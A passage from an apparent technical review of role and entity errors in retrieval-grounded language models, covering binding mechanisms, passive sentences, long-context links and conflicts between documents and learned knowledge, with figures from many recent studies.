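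Another remedy is to replace pronouns with names before indexing. *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) used a language model to do this and found that retrieval improved as the number of pronouns fell. However, the model can choose the wrong name. If "she" means Harlow in "Okoye spoke to Harlow before she sued Brent", but the model replaces it with "Okoye", the index will contain a wrong-entity error, and any later search that returns the passage will present the error as source text.

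### Graphs of entities and events

Some systems index people and events separately from the text. In *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) start with the question of who was jinxing Harry's broom during his first Quidditch match in the first Harry Potter novel. An early passage points to Snape. The reader learns only later that Quirrell was responsible and that Snape was trying to stop him, so a search that returns only the early passage supports the wrong answer.

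In their system, a language model lists the entities and events in each passage and writes a short description of each. Software links an entity to an event if both come from the same passage and the entity's name appears in the event's description. The model also links events to each other, with labels such as "causes", "counteracts" and "reveals". When a question matches one event, the system follows these links one step, so it can get from the scene with the broom to the later revelation.

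Zhang and colleagues compared systems on 1,028 questions about 18 stories, with six model judges rating the answers from 1 to 10. Their best version averaged 6.40, and ordinary RAG averaged 5.39. In the best version, the model first drafts an answer without the document, and the search then uses that draft. Without this step, their system scored 6.13, slightly below two older graph systems at 6.25 and 6.23. Drafting first may work well for famous stories that the model has already learned. With a company's private files, the draft would be a guess, and it could pull the search towards a familiar answer, much as Avigad and colleagues describe.

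Harlow and Brent would both have a link to the lawsuit, but neither link would show who brought it. That information stays in the description, and if the model wrote the description with the parties reversed, the index would contain a role swap. If the description mentioned only "the plaintiff", Harlow would have no link. The system does pass the original passages along with the graph, so the answering model could still detect such errors. The judges rated only final answers, so their scores don't measure how many of the links and descriptions were wrong.

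### Rerankers and long contexts

Engineers can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a reranker can sort out the roles after the vector search, because it reads the question and each shortlisted passage together. SwitchIR partly supports them. The larger reranker got 80.5% of single decisions right on the template pairs, while no embedding model reached 60%. But it got all four decisions right for fewer than half of the pairs, even the natural ones, although it made no errors on the include-and-exclude control.

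Much depends on how a reranker compares the texts. A cheap method called late interaction keeps a vector for every token and scores a passage by

(1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*q*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

where *q*₁ to *q*ₘ are the vectors of the question's tokens and the *c*ⱼ are those of the passage. Each token in the question simply takes its best match anywhere in the passage, so exchanging two names changes little. Ralev and colleagues found that this method ranked ordinary search results well but scored near-misses almost as if they were identical. A small neural network that read the whole grid of token similarities separated them much better, after training on such pairs.

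A reranker cannot recover a name that is missing from the passage. Hou and Chen (2026), in *ConTra*, describe a search for a company's operating income that returns a table from the wrong company, because the heading with the company's name is in another passage. They tested adding a short model-written introduction to each passage. On ConTEB, the final ranking scored 0.648 without introductions, 0.692 when only the vector search used them, 0.694 when only the reranker did, and 0.759 when both did. The reranker and the added context solve different parts of the problem, so a system may need both.

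The other reply is to skip the search and give the model whole documents, so that it sees each pronoun along with the name it refers to. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models reasoned worse over very long inputs, but those tests predate today's models. Their own method is evidence that models can work from whole documents, because they created their benchmark by giving models each complete story and having them write the questions and reference answers. For a single report or novel, a long context may remove most of the difficulties of search. A collection of millions of documents still needs a search step, and a model that receives the right passage can still mix up who did what while reading it.

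## How a model links people to actions within a text

Suppose the search has worked and the sentence about Harlow's lawsuit against Brent is in the model's context. Harlow and Brent are fictional, so nothing in the training text makes either of them more likely to be the plaintiff, and the model has to use the sentence itself to determine who sued whom.

Binding is how a model links a participant to its action or attribute within a text. To get a claim about who did what right, the model has to find the right event in the text and then give that event's participants the right roles. Picking the wrong event usually causes a wrong-entity error, while picking the right event but reversing the parties causes a role swap. Research on binding has mostly focused on finding the right event.

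### Who loves pie?

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models answer questions about texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." A language model has a vector for each token and revises these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. By the end of the question "Who loves pie?", the last token's vector must contain something that leads to "Ann". The researchers found three kinds of signal in that vector.

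The positional signal records which clause the question is about. "Pie" is in the second clause, so the answer is the person in that clause. The lexical signal is the word from the question, which the model uses to find whatever is in the same clause. The reflexive signal is a direct pointer to the answer. As the model processes the text, it stores a pointer to "Ann" at "pie", and it retrieves that pointer when it answers the question.

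The pointer makes up for the fact that information flows only from earlier words to later ones. The lexical signal works for the question "What does Ann love?" because "pie" comes after "Ann", so the vector for "pie" can include her name. It fails for "Who loves pie?" because the vector for "Ann" can't include a word that comes later.

To separate the three signals, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used patching, which means replacing part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run. They worked with pairs of texts like these:

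| | Text | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. | What does Tim love? | tea |
| B | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. | What does Ann love? | pie |

They ran the model on text B and saved the vector of the last token from the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Then they ran the model on text A and put the saved vector in the same place. Each signal now leads to a different answer:

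- The question in B was about the second clause, so the positional signal leads to jam, the second item in A.
- It was about Ann, so the lexical signal leads to ale, which Ann loves in A.
- Its answer was pie, so the pointer leads to pie.

If the model still answers "tea", the patch had no effect.

Earlier researchers had explained models' answers by position alone, but the best evidence for this came from texts with only two or three clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the positional signal still determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause. When it pointed to a middle clause, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring clauses, so the signal still gave an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed precise and had more influence. The researchers found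 the same pattern in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They summarised it in a formula for the score that the model gives to the answer in clause *i*:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*₁ · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*₂ · 1(*i* = *l*) + *w*₃ · 1(*i* = *r*)

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve around *p*, and its width σ depends on *p*'s place in the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single clause, by a weight that also depends on that clause's place in the list. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A version in which the model used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the clauses (0.50).

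A model can still answer correctly when its positional signal is blurred. Patching makes the three signals disagree, but in an ordinary text they all point to the same clause. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer they agreed on. However, no name in these texts appeared in more than one clause. In a list of 20 lawsuits, Harlow might be a party to five, so her name alone wouldn't identify the right one. If the model had to rely on the blurred positional signal, its most likely mistake would be to pick a neighbouring case.

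Longer texts may make this worse. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The lexical signal also weakened.

These experiments provide little evidence about role swaps, however. Each role drew on its own set of words, with people doing the loving and things like pie being loved, so a model could answer "Who loves pie?" by finding the only person in the right clause, without using the grammar. That wouldn't work for Harlow and Brent, since either could have sued the other.

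### Sentences that work in both directions

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with 94 sentences in which either participant could plausibly have done the action, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and wrote four variations of each. They then measured how close each variation's vector was to the original's, and asked people to rate the similarity of the same kinds of pairs from 1 to 100. In the table, rank 1 is the variation closest to the original.

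| Variation | Roles | Grammatical form | Rank in all four models | Similarity according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer. | Reversed | Same | 1 | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Same | Different | 2 | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer. | Same | Same | 3 | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | Reversed | Different | 4 | Low |

In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all from 2023 or earlier, reversing the roles in a sentence changed its vector less than putting the sentence in the passive. People, by contrast, rated the passive about as similar to the original as the version with near-synonyms, and the role-reversed sentence about as different as the version in which everything had changed. The researchers kept ratings from 117 of the 120 participants.

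The result fits with search, where two passages that differ only in which party did what often get nearly the same vector. But a model writing an answer only needs to find the roles somewhere in its internal state, rather than compare whole sentences. A small part of a vector could hold the roles without much effect on overall similarity.

Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions. These ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and each also had a version with the giver and receiver swapped. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on constructions it hadn't seen. When the classifier used the models' sentence vectors, its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

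The classifier did better with attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that determine how much each token takes from the others. With the best head in BERT, it was right 79% of the time. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions. For comparison, about 70% of people rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles. The researchers could test heads only in BERT, because their method needs attention in both directions, and in the other three models tokens attend only to earlier ones.

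So even a model from 2018 identified roles in some of its parts, although this information had little influence on its overall representation of a sentence. These findings don't show how often a current model would answer "Who saved the author?" wrongly. Denning and colleagues asked the models no questions, partly because a wrong answer might only mean that a model had misinterpreted a word like "agent". They also left out models with further training on human feedback, because they wanted to know what word prediction teaches on its own. The models in today's grounded systems have had a great deal of training on human feedback.

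### Passives and other reversals

Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, tested eight recent open models that accept both images and text. In one part of the test, the model received only a sentence about two people, one in red and one in blue, and had to say which of them was performing the action. The sentences covered 12 actions in six languages. Half of the sentences named the person acted upon first, as in "Blue is pushed by red." A model that always assumes the first person named is the one acting would get all of those wrong.

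Some models did make this kind of mistake. Qwen3-VL-8B did poorly on English passives. MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B had trouble with German sentences that put the person acted upon first. In another part of the test, which involved judging whether a sentence matched an image, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right for only 18.8% of these German sentences. Guessing would give 50%, so it probably relied on the order of the names.

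Qwen3-VL-32B, a later model of the same size, was nearly perfect in the matching task, and InternVL3.5-38B was right at least 90% of the time when the person acted upon came first. Both must usually have identified the roles in the sentence correctly. Small differences between models mean little, because the text part of the test had at most 24 different sentences for each language and word order. Still, the best of these open models could handle a short passive sentence in several languages, so a sentence like "Brent was sued by Harlow" in a report shouldn't cause them much difficulty.

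Verbs such as "push" and "sue" appear many times in training text in both active and passive sentences, so a model could learn both patterns for each verb without learning how they are related. To test whether models have a general rule, Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, invented the verb "blorked". People and models first learned from active sentences which nouns could be its subject and which could be its object. They then had to put the same nouns in the right places in passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

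The experiment had three versions, which differed in how easily a learner could guess a meaning for the verb:

- White things blorked red things, which fits no English verb.
- Buildings blorked vehicles, which fits a few less common verbs, such as "shelter".
- People blorked drinks, which fits "drink", "sip" and several others.

Forty people took part in each of the first two versions, and their accuracy was not reliably lower for passives than for actives. All six models did worse on passives in both versions. In the third, where "blorked" could pass for a word like "drank", BERT did about as well on passives as on actives, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that people can apply a purely grammatical rule, while these models need a familiar verb with a similar meaning.

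The comparison somewhat overstates how well people did, because the researchers excluded 16 of 56 participants from the first version and 22 of 62 from the second, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. They learned the verb through further training, whereas a grounded system meets new words in the supplied documents. The finding probably matters little for ordinary verbs, but it could matter for in-house jargon, if a company's staff use a verb that appears in hardly any public text and the model has to work out from a passive sentence who did it to whom.

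### Two actions that share an object

Some sentences are hard for much larger models too. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models pairs of sentences like this:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

They then supplied the beginning of an answer, such as "Alice is the one who consumes", in 400 prompts and checked whether the model's next word was "food" or "drinks". Guessing gives 50% accuracy. A score of 75% isn't success either, because a model could reach it by linking only one person to each object and guessing the other.

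Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, regularly got answers wrong, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recent frontier models at the time, were the most consistently successful.

Models did much better when the same facts were worded differently. With four separate sentences ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." and so on), most were almost perfect. They also did far better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which still mentions the object only once. Bogdan and Lindsey explain the difference by where the model can store each link. In the original sentence, both verbs come before "food", so the vector for "food", or for the full stop after it, has to hold both links. When the names come last, the model can store one link with "Alice" and the other with "Bob".

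Experiments on Qwen3-32B suggest why two links in one place cause difficulty. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the vectors for Bob's sentence hold information about Bob in a "current-entity slot" and a copy of the information about Alice in a "prior-entity slot". Patching the copy changed the model's answers to "Who came after Alice?" but hardly changed its answers about whether anyone was tall or who the tall person was. So the model had a usable copy of the fact but didn't draw on it for the kind of question that a user of a grounded system would ask.

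Lawyers write sentences like this. A summary of a dispute might say that Harlow drafted and Meyer signed the lease, while Meyer drafted and Harlow signed the loan agreement. If a user asks what Harlow signed, a model that mixes up the links will name the lease. A model that can reason in writing before it answers may well split the sentence into simple statements. Bogdan and Lindsey say that reasoning models often do this, but they didn't test it, and their results describe models that have to answer at once.

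Someone preparing documents could also have a model split such sentences before indexing. This carries the same risk as having a model replace pronouns with names.

### Links that are far from the question

In a grounded system, the sentence that matters may be thousands of tokens away from the question. With the default settings of OpenAI's file search tool, the passages alone can come to 16,000 tokens. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, tested how small models cope with distance. Their basic task has this form:

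> KEY1 = apple … KEY2 = banana … What is KEY1?

Each ellipsis stands for a stretch of filler. The researchers made the task harder by scattering the competing word, here "banana", through the filler 12 times. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 99.9% of the time with 128 tokens in each stretch, 10.7% of the time with 256, and never with 1,024. About 50 words were possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 2% of the time. In the longer texts, nearly all of the model's mistakes were other words from this set, so it still gave the right kind of answer but linked the wrong word to the key.

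The researchers then restated the correct link every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens in each stretch, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. They repeated the experiment with other models and with a harder task, in which one key received three values in turn and the model had to give the first.

| Model | Task | Tokens in each stretch | Correct without restating | Correct with restating |
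|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Two keys | 2,048 | 0% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Two keys | 1,024 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First value | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | First value | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | First value | 1,024 | 44.0% | 96.8% |

Distance doesn't affect all models alike, since Gemma 2 2B needed no help with two keys even though it is the smallest of the three. Restating helped in most of the other cases. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B with the longest filler. It no longer named any of the possible answers, and restating the right one made almost no difference.

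The researchers knew the right answer and restated it near the question. To use restatement as a remedy, a deployed model would have to find the relevant sentence itself and copy it out before answering. That might still help, because the model could handle one step at a time. But if it copied out the wrong lawsuit, or reversed the parties in the right one, the restatement would probably make the wrong answer more likely. Karim and colleagues designed a version with false restatements but published results only for correct ones.

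A system can also shorten the distance without restating anything, by sending fewer passages or placing the most relevant one last. Larger models may not need either change. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time in a test with eight pairs and a short stretch of random filler. It also reports that when models were wrong, the right link could often still be read from their internal state.

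### From test sentences to real documents

Researchers wrote nearly all of these texts for their experiments, which makes the results clear because nobody can attribute a wrong answer about Alice and Bob to something else the model had read about them. But the texts also leave out much of what makes real documents difficult. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used filler sentences that contain no people or things to track, while a news report on a lawsuit may mention a dozen people and refer to each in several ways.

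Karim and colleagues came somewhat closer with a task in the form of notes, using two larger models. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating raised accuracy from 43% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82% to 100% for Gemma 2 9B. Distance was only part of the difficulty, because without filler Llama was right just 43.5% of the time and Gemma 33%, largely because Gemma often declined to answer.

Karim and colleagues also used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. By their figures, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 66% correctly without restating and 65% with it. The questions often call for inference, so a reminder of a single link may have helped little. They leave open whether the failures in their artificial tasks explain errors in answering questions about documents.

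*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from tasks that resemble office work, in which models had to send emails, move meetings and delete files. No model chose the wrong tool, but models from every family sometimes used the right tool on the wrong target, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. In some tasks, several old documents fitted the request equally well, so the model's error was failing to ask which one the user meant, not misreading the text.

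A good current model probably gets the roles right nearly every time in a short passage that reports one event in plain words. The best recent open models did well on passives, and most models in *Slot Machines* were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. There is less reason for confidence when a passage reports many similar events with the same parties, or puts two actions in one sentence. The strongest models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer their makers' latest, and newer ones may do better.

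None of these studies measured how often a model reverses the parties when it answers from real reports. Researchers could measure this by replacing the names in such reports with invented ones and asking current models who did what. If the real names were left in, any expectations a model already had about those people and companies could also affect its answers.

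## When the documents contradict what the model has learned

Most documents are about real people and companies that a model may have read about in training. From training, a model has both remembered facts about particular people, such as who directed a famous film, and expectations about who usually does what. For example, a nanny tutors a boy more often than the reverse. If a document names a different director or reports the less usual arrangement, the model may answer from what it learned and ignore the text.

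A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between the supplied documents and what the model has learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from contradictions between passages and from inconsistencies within the model's learned knowledge, which can make the model answer differently when someone rewords the question. The third premise, that the model follows the passage, concerns only knowledge conflicts.

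### Replacing a name to create a conflict

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced entity substitution in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. It became the standard way to create conflicts between a passage and what a model has learned. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

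They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases where the model gave the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share where it gave the substitute. The ratio excludes cases where it gave neither. If a model gave the original answer in 20 of 100 cases, the substitute in 50 and something else in 30, *M* would be 20/70, or about 29%.

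The models were versions of T5, a family of language models from Google, which the researchers had trained further on a set of questions. On questions from that set, and on new ones with the same answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). In one experiment, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training. If the search used during training often returned passages that lacked the answer, the model learned to answer without relying on them.

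To fix this, the researchers added altered passages to the training data, which cut the figure from 29.5% to 2.6%. Ju, Wang and Zhang have since automated this method in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) and released 99,094 examples. Their software finds the answer in a passage and replaces it throughout with another of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. The replacement becomes the correct answer for training.

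The results don't always make sense. One passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another published example, the altered passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives, but the answer marked as faithful is Sri Lanka. Training on that example would teach a model to contradict the text. All 200 examples in the researchers' quality check passed, but they came from the half of the dataset that doesn't include the rufiyaa question.

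### Models that silently correct a source

A conflict is easy to see when a question has one short answer, but in a summary a model can replace a name without anyone noticing, especially if the new name is the true one. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. If a teacher asks for a summary and the model writes that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, the summary is true but hides the student's mistake.

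The researchers altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts in two ways. The "soft" method takes the vector *v* of a name, adds random noise *δ*, and picks the word whose vector is closest to the result:

*v̂* = *v* + *αδ*

The number *α* sets the amount of noise, and a little noise might change "Einstein" to "Bohr". In the "hard" method, GPT-4o suggests a different name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. The researchers then asked models to summarise the texts and counted a silent correction whenever a summary contained the original name but not the altered one.

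Most summaries left out most of the names, which makes the published rates look low. The table therefore also gives corrections as a share of the altered names that the summary mentioned, in either their altered or original form.

| Model | Soft: share of all altered names | Soft: share of those mentioned | Hard: share of all altered names | Hard: share of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |
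| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |

When GPT-4.1 mentioned a name that the soft method had altered, it restored the original about a third of the time. The hard method led to far fewer corrections, perhaps because its replacements read more naturally. The soft method replaces even names of several words with a single word, so some of its changes may have looked like obvious mistakes.

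Larger models generally made more corrections, probably because they know more facts. The small reasoning model o4-mini was an exception, with the highest soft rate, 7.7% of all altered names. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of altered names in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% in the last quarter. Much of that gap arises because summaries seldom mention names from the end. Among names that appeared in the summary, the rates were about 41% and 21%.

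The prompt in these tests only asked the model to summarise the text. When the researchers added "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and told the model not to use its own knowledge, the rate roughly halved. Most grounded systems already include a similar instruction, so the lower rate is a better guide to them, though it is still well above zero.

Learned associations can also lead a model to name the wrong person when nothing in the prompt is false. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart had recorded for Warner Bros. but had not been associated with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton had been associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that the model associates Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton, and that this association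 outweighed the explicit exclusion.

To test where such associations come from, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and trained models on facts about them, repeating some facts more often for one person than for the other. The more unequal the repetition, the more the models favoured the person who had appeared more often with that fact. The tests used short descriptions and no supplied documents, but the same thing could happen when a report identifies someone only by description. Given "the founder who did not join the lawsuit", for example, a model might name the more famous founder.

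### Studies in which the text usually wins

In other experiments, models appear to follow the document far more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books. Each document was a single, confidently worded sentence with a wrong answer, such as the name of another director. The table shows how often each model gave that wrong answer. The last two rows cover a subset of 100 questions.

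| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone, no instruction | 98% | 99% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| After the model had given its own answer | 84% | 85% | 96% | 73% | 53% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 6% | 8% | 12% | 51% | 71% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. When told to use only the document, every model followed the document, even about well-known facts. A model that had already answered the question was more likely to stick to its answer, especially if the fact was well known. When GPT-5.5 had already answered, it accepted the false sentence for 95% of the most obscure facts but only 71% of the best-known ones. This could matter in a chat, where a user may ask a question before uploading the document.

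Medical evidence is a harder test, because there are good reasons for a model not to accept everything it reads. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions about whether a treatment works better than an alternative, each paired with clinical trial reports. They then replaced the treatment in both the question and the reports with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

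The nine models often answered "uncertain" about the strange treatments when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had about the real treatments. A prompt that encouraged scepticism made little difference. Even with that prompt, replacing a real treatment with a strange one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Some responses identified a problem but explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

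Longpre and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in 2021. When they replaced a number or date with a name, which makes the passage nonsensical, their model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

### What makes the results differ

Jeripity Venkata attributes the models' tendency to keep their learned answers in the 2021 study to the passages. Substitution changes one name but leaves the rest of the text, including clues such as the date 1917 that a model can use to reject Taiwan. A short false sentence contains no such clues. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. The medical study counts against it, because models accepted a trial report about a SIM card even though the report was full of details that don't fit one.

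The 2021 models' training probably explains more. They had seen many of the test questions with their original answers, and had often learned to answer even when the passage didn't help. Today's models have had much more training in following instructions and using supplied text. The medical study is an imperfect comparison, though, because its question also named the strange treatment. The model therefore had no remembered answer to give instead, only general knowledge that SIM cards don't cure anything.

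The number of passages that contradict what the model has learned also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models with good search results relied mostly on the retrieved passages. Some memorisation (2–15%) remained even when the researchers altered every passage that contained the answer, and when they altered only some, the models tended to give the original answer. A collection in which most reports describe a lawsuit correctly and one swaps the plaintiff and defendant would resemble the case where only some passages were altered.

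The type of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. To answer a question about a film's director, the model only has to copy one name from one sentence. In a summary, it has to restate many facts in its own words, and it could revert to the familiar name each time it writes one. Li and colleagues did find that models also followed the altered text less often in multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4.1 chose the altered name over the original only 64% of the time with hard changes. But they wrote the questions from the original texts and could alter any name in those texts, so some questions may have mentioned people who were no longer in the passage.

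Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that settle a conflict. Early work found that some attention heads promote remembered answers and others promote answers from the text. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, later experiments showed that the same heads can switch from promoting one kind of answer to the other when the conflict changes slightly. Switching off one set of heads is therefore unlikely to fix the problem reliably.

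### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

In real use nobody has altered the documents, so it is hard to tell whether an answer came from the text or from learned knowledge. Elchafei and colleagues tried to find out by having three models answer the same questions from the evidence alone, from the evidence plus learned knowledge, and with no evidence. They first split each question into smaller ones, called facets, which gave 11,007 from medical questions and 24,039 from questions about Wikipedia articles.

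They label a facet "evidence overridden" if the search found relevant text and the model failed when restricted to that text, but succeeded when it could use learned knowledge. This label applied to 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the Wikipedia ones, while the search failed in only 7.0% and 5.8%. The researchers conclude that models ignore good evidence far more often than the search fails to supply it.

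Their own example can be read differently. One facet was the question of which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. The search returned passages with high similarity scores. The model replied that it had no answer when restricted to the evidence, and named Billy Vessels when allowed to use learned knowledge. No retrieved passage supported that name, and the support score was 0.00. The passages were on the right topic but evidently didn't contain the answer, so the model was right to decline.

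The label therefore covers both cases in which a model ignored sufficient evidence and cases in which it filled a gap, so the 42.3% does not measure how often learned knowledge conflicted with the documents. The figure does show how much learned knowledge contributes when a system allows its use.

Supplied text can also override a model's correct knowledge. When asked without documents about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb". When given documents and allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered "Bosnian".

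### Expectations about who does what

A model needs no memory of a particular lawsuit to have an opinion about who probably sued. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), an early study of such expectations, used pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom:

- The king exiled the rebel.
- The rebel exiled the king.

A model that has learned how the world usually works should give "The king exiled the rebel" a higher probability than "The rebel exiled the king." The study found that models were better at rejecting impossible events, such as a lifeless object acting on a person, than at ranking two possible events. This preference becomes a problem only if a document reports that the rebel exiled the king and the model reverses the roles.

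Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, come closest to testing this. Their sentences place one clause inside another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". In half of them the events are plausible. In the other half the researchers gave each participant another's usual action, which produced sentences like this one:

> The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail.

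Suppose a supplied document reads, "The mailman seated the waiter, and the waiter delivered the mail." A model that relied on its expectations would claim that the waiter seated the mailman, which is a role swap, and that the mailman delivered the mail.

When three models answered without written reasoning, their overall accuracy on questions about who did something to a given participant was 74.6% for plausible sentences and 59.5% for implausible ones. This gap varied with the number of nested clauses in the sentence. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest questions, which asked what someone did or who did it.

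| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

When the grammar was easy, the model mostly read the roles correctly whether they were plausible or not. It seems to have relied on expectations when it couldn't follow the grammar. Written reasoning removed most of this effect for this model, though it didn't always help others. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that anyone in one sentence had read a mailman his rights, although the grammar showed that a teacher had.

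The plausible and implausible sentences use different nouns and verbs, and some of the implausible ones are very strange, with animals that "trumpeted at" each other, so part of the gap may come from odd wording rather than unexpected roles. Six nested clauses are also rare outside linguistics, but contracts and court judgments sometimes nest two or three, and the gap had appeared by the third level.

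People also use expectations, and should when a sentence has two readings. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used Turkish sentences like "the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters", in which either person could have run. Among 86 Turkish speakers, the share who chose the person named by the main noun, here the bodyguard, was 65.2% when that reading was more plausible and 26.3% when the other was.

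The shifts in three language models were 0, +10 and −20 points. With only 20 to 40 sentences per model, none of these was distinguishable from zero, and two of the models were very small. The test also compared the probabilities of two continuations, whereas people answered a question. Still, it gives no sign that these models weigh plausibility as people do. A model could rely too much on expectations when the grammar settles who did what, and too little when the grammar leaves it open.

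### Why substitution does not test role swaps

Entity substitution tests one kind of role error. If the US declares war on Taiwan in the altered passage and the model answers Germany, it has put the wrong participant into the event. But the US still declares the war in that passage, and no participants have swapped roles.

The construction rules of *Faithfulness-QA* make role swaps impossible, because a replacement must not appear anywhere in the original passage and a role swap uses two names from the same passage. The software discarded 237 candidates for breaking this rule. The rule prevents errors like replacing "Harlow" with "Brent" throughout the Harlow sentence, which would produce "Brent sued Brent after Brent's auditor, Okoye, told the regulator about missing funds". To exchange the names properly, the software would have to replace both at once.

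In October 2026, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* used NQ-Swap, a set of conflict questions that pairs each question with a passage containing a substituted answer. Despite its name, even NQ-Swap doesn't exchange two participants.

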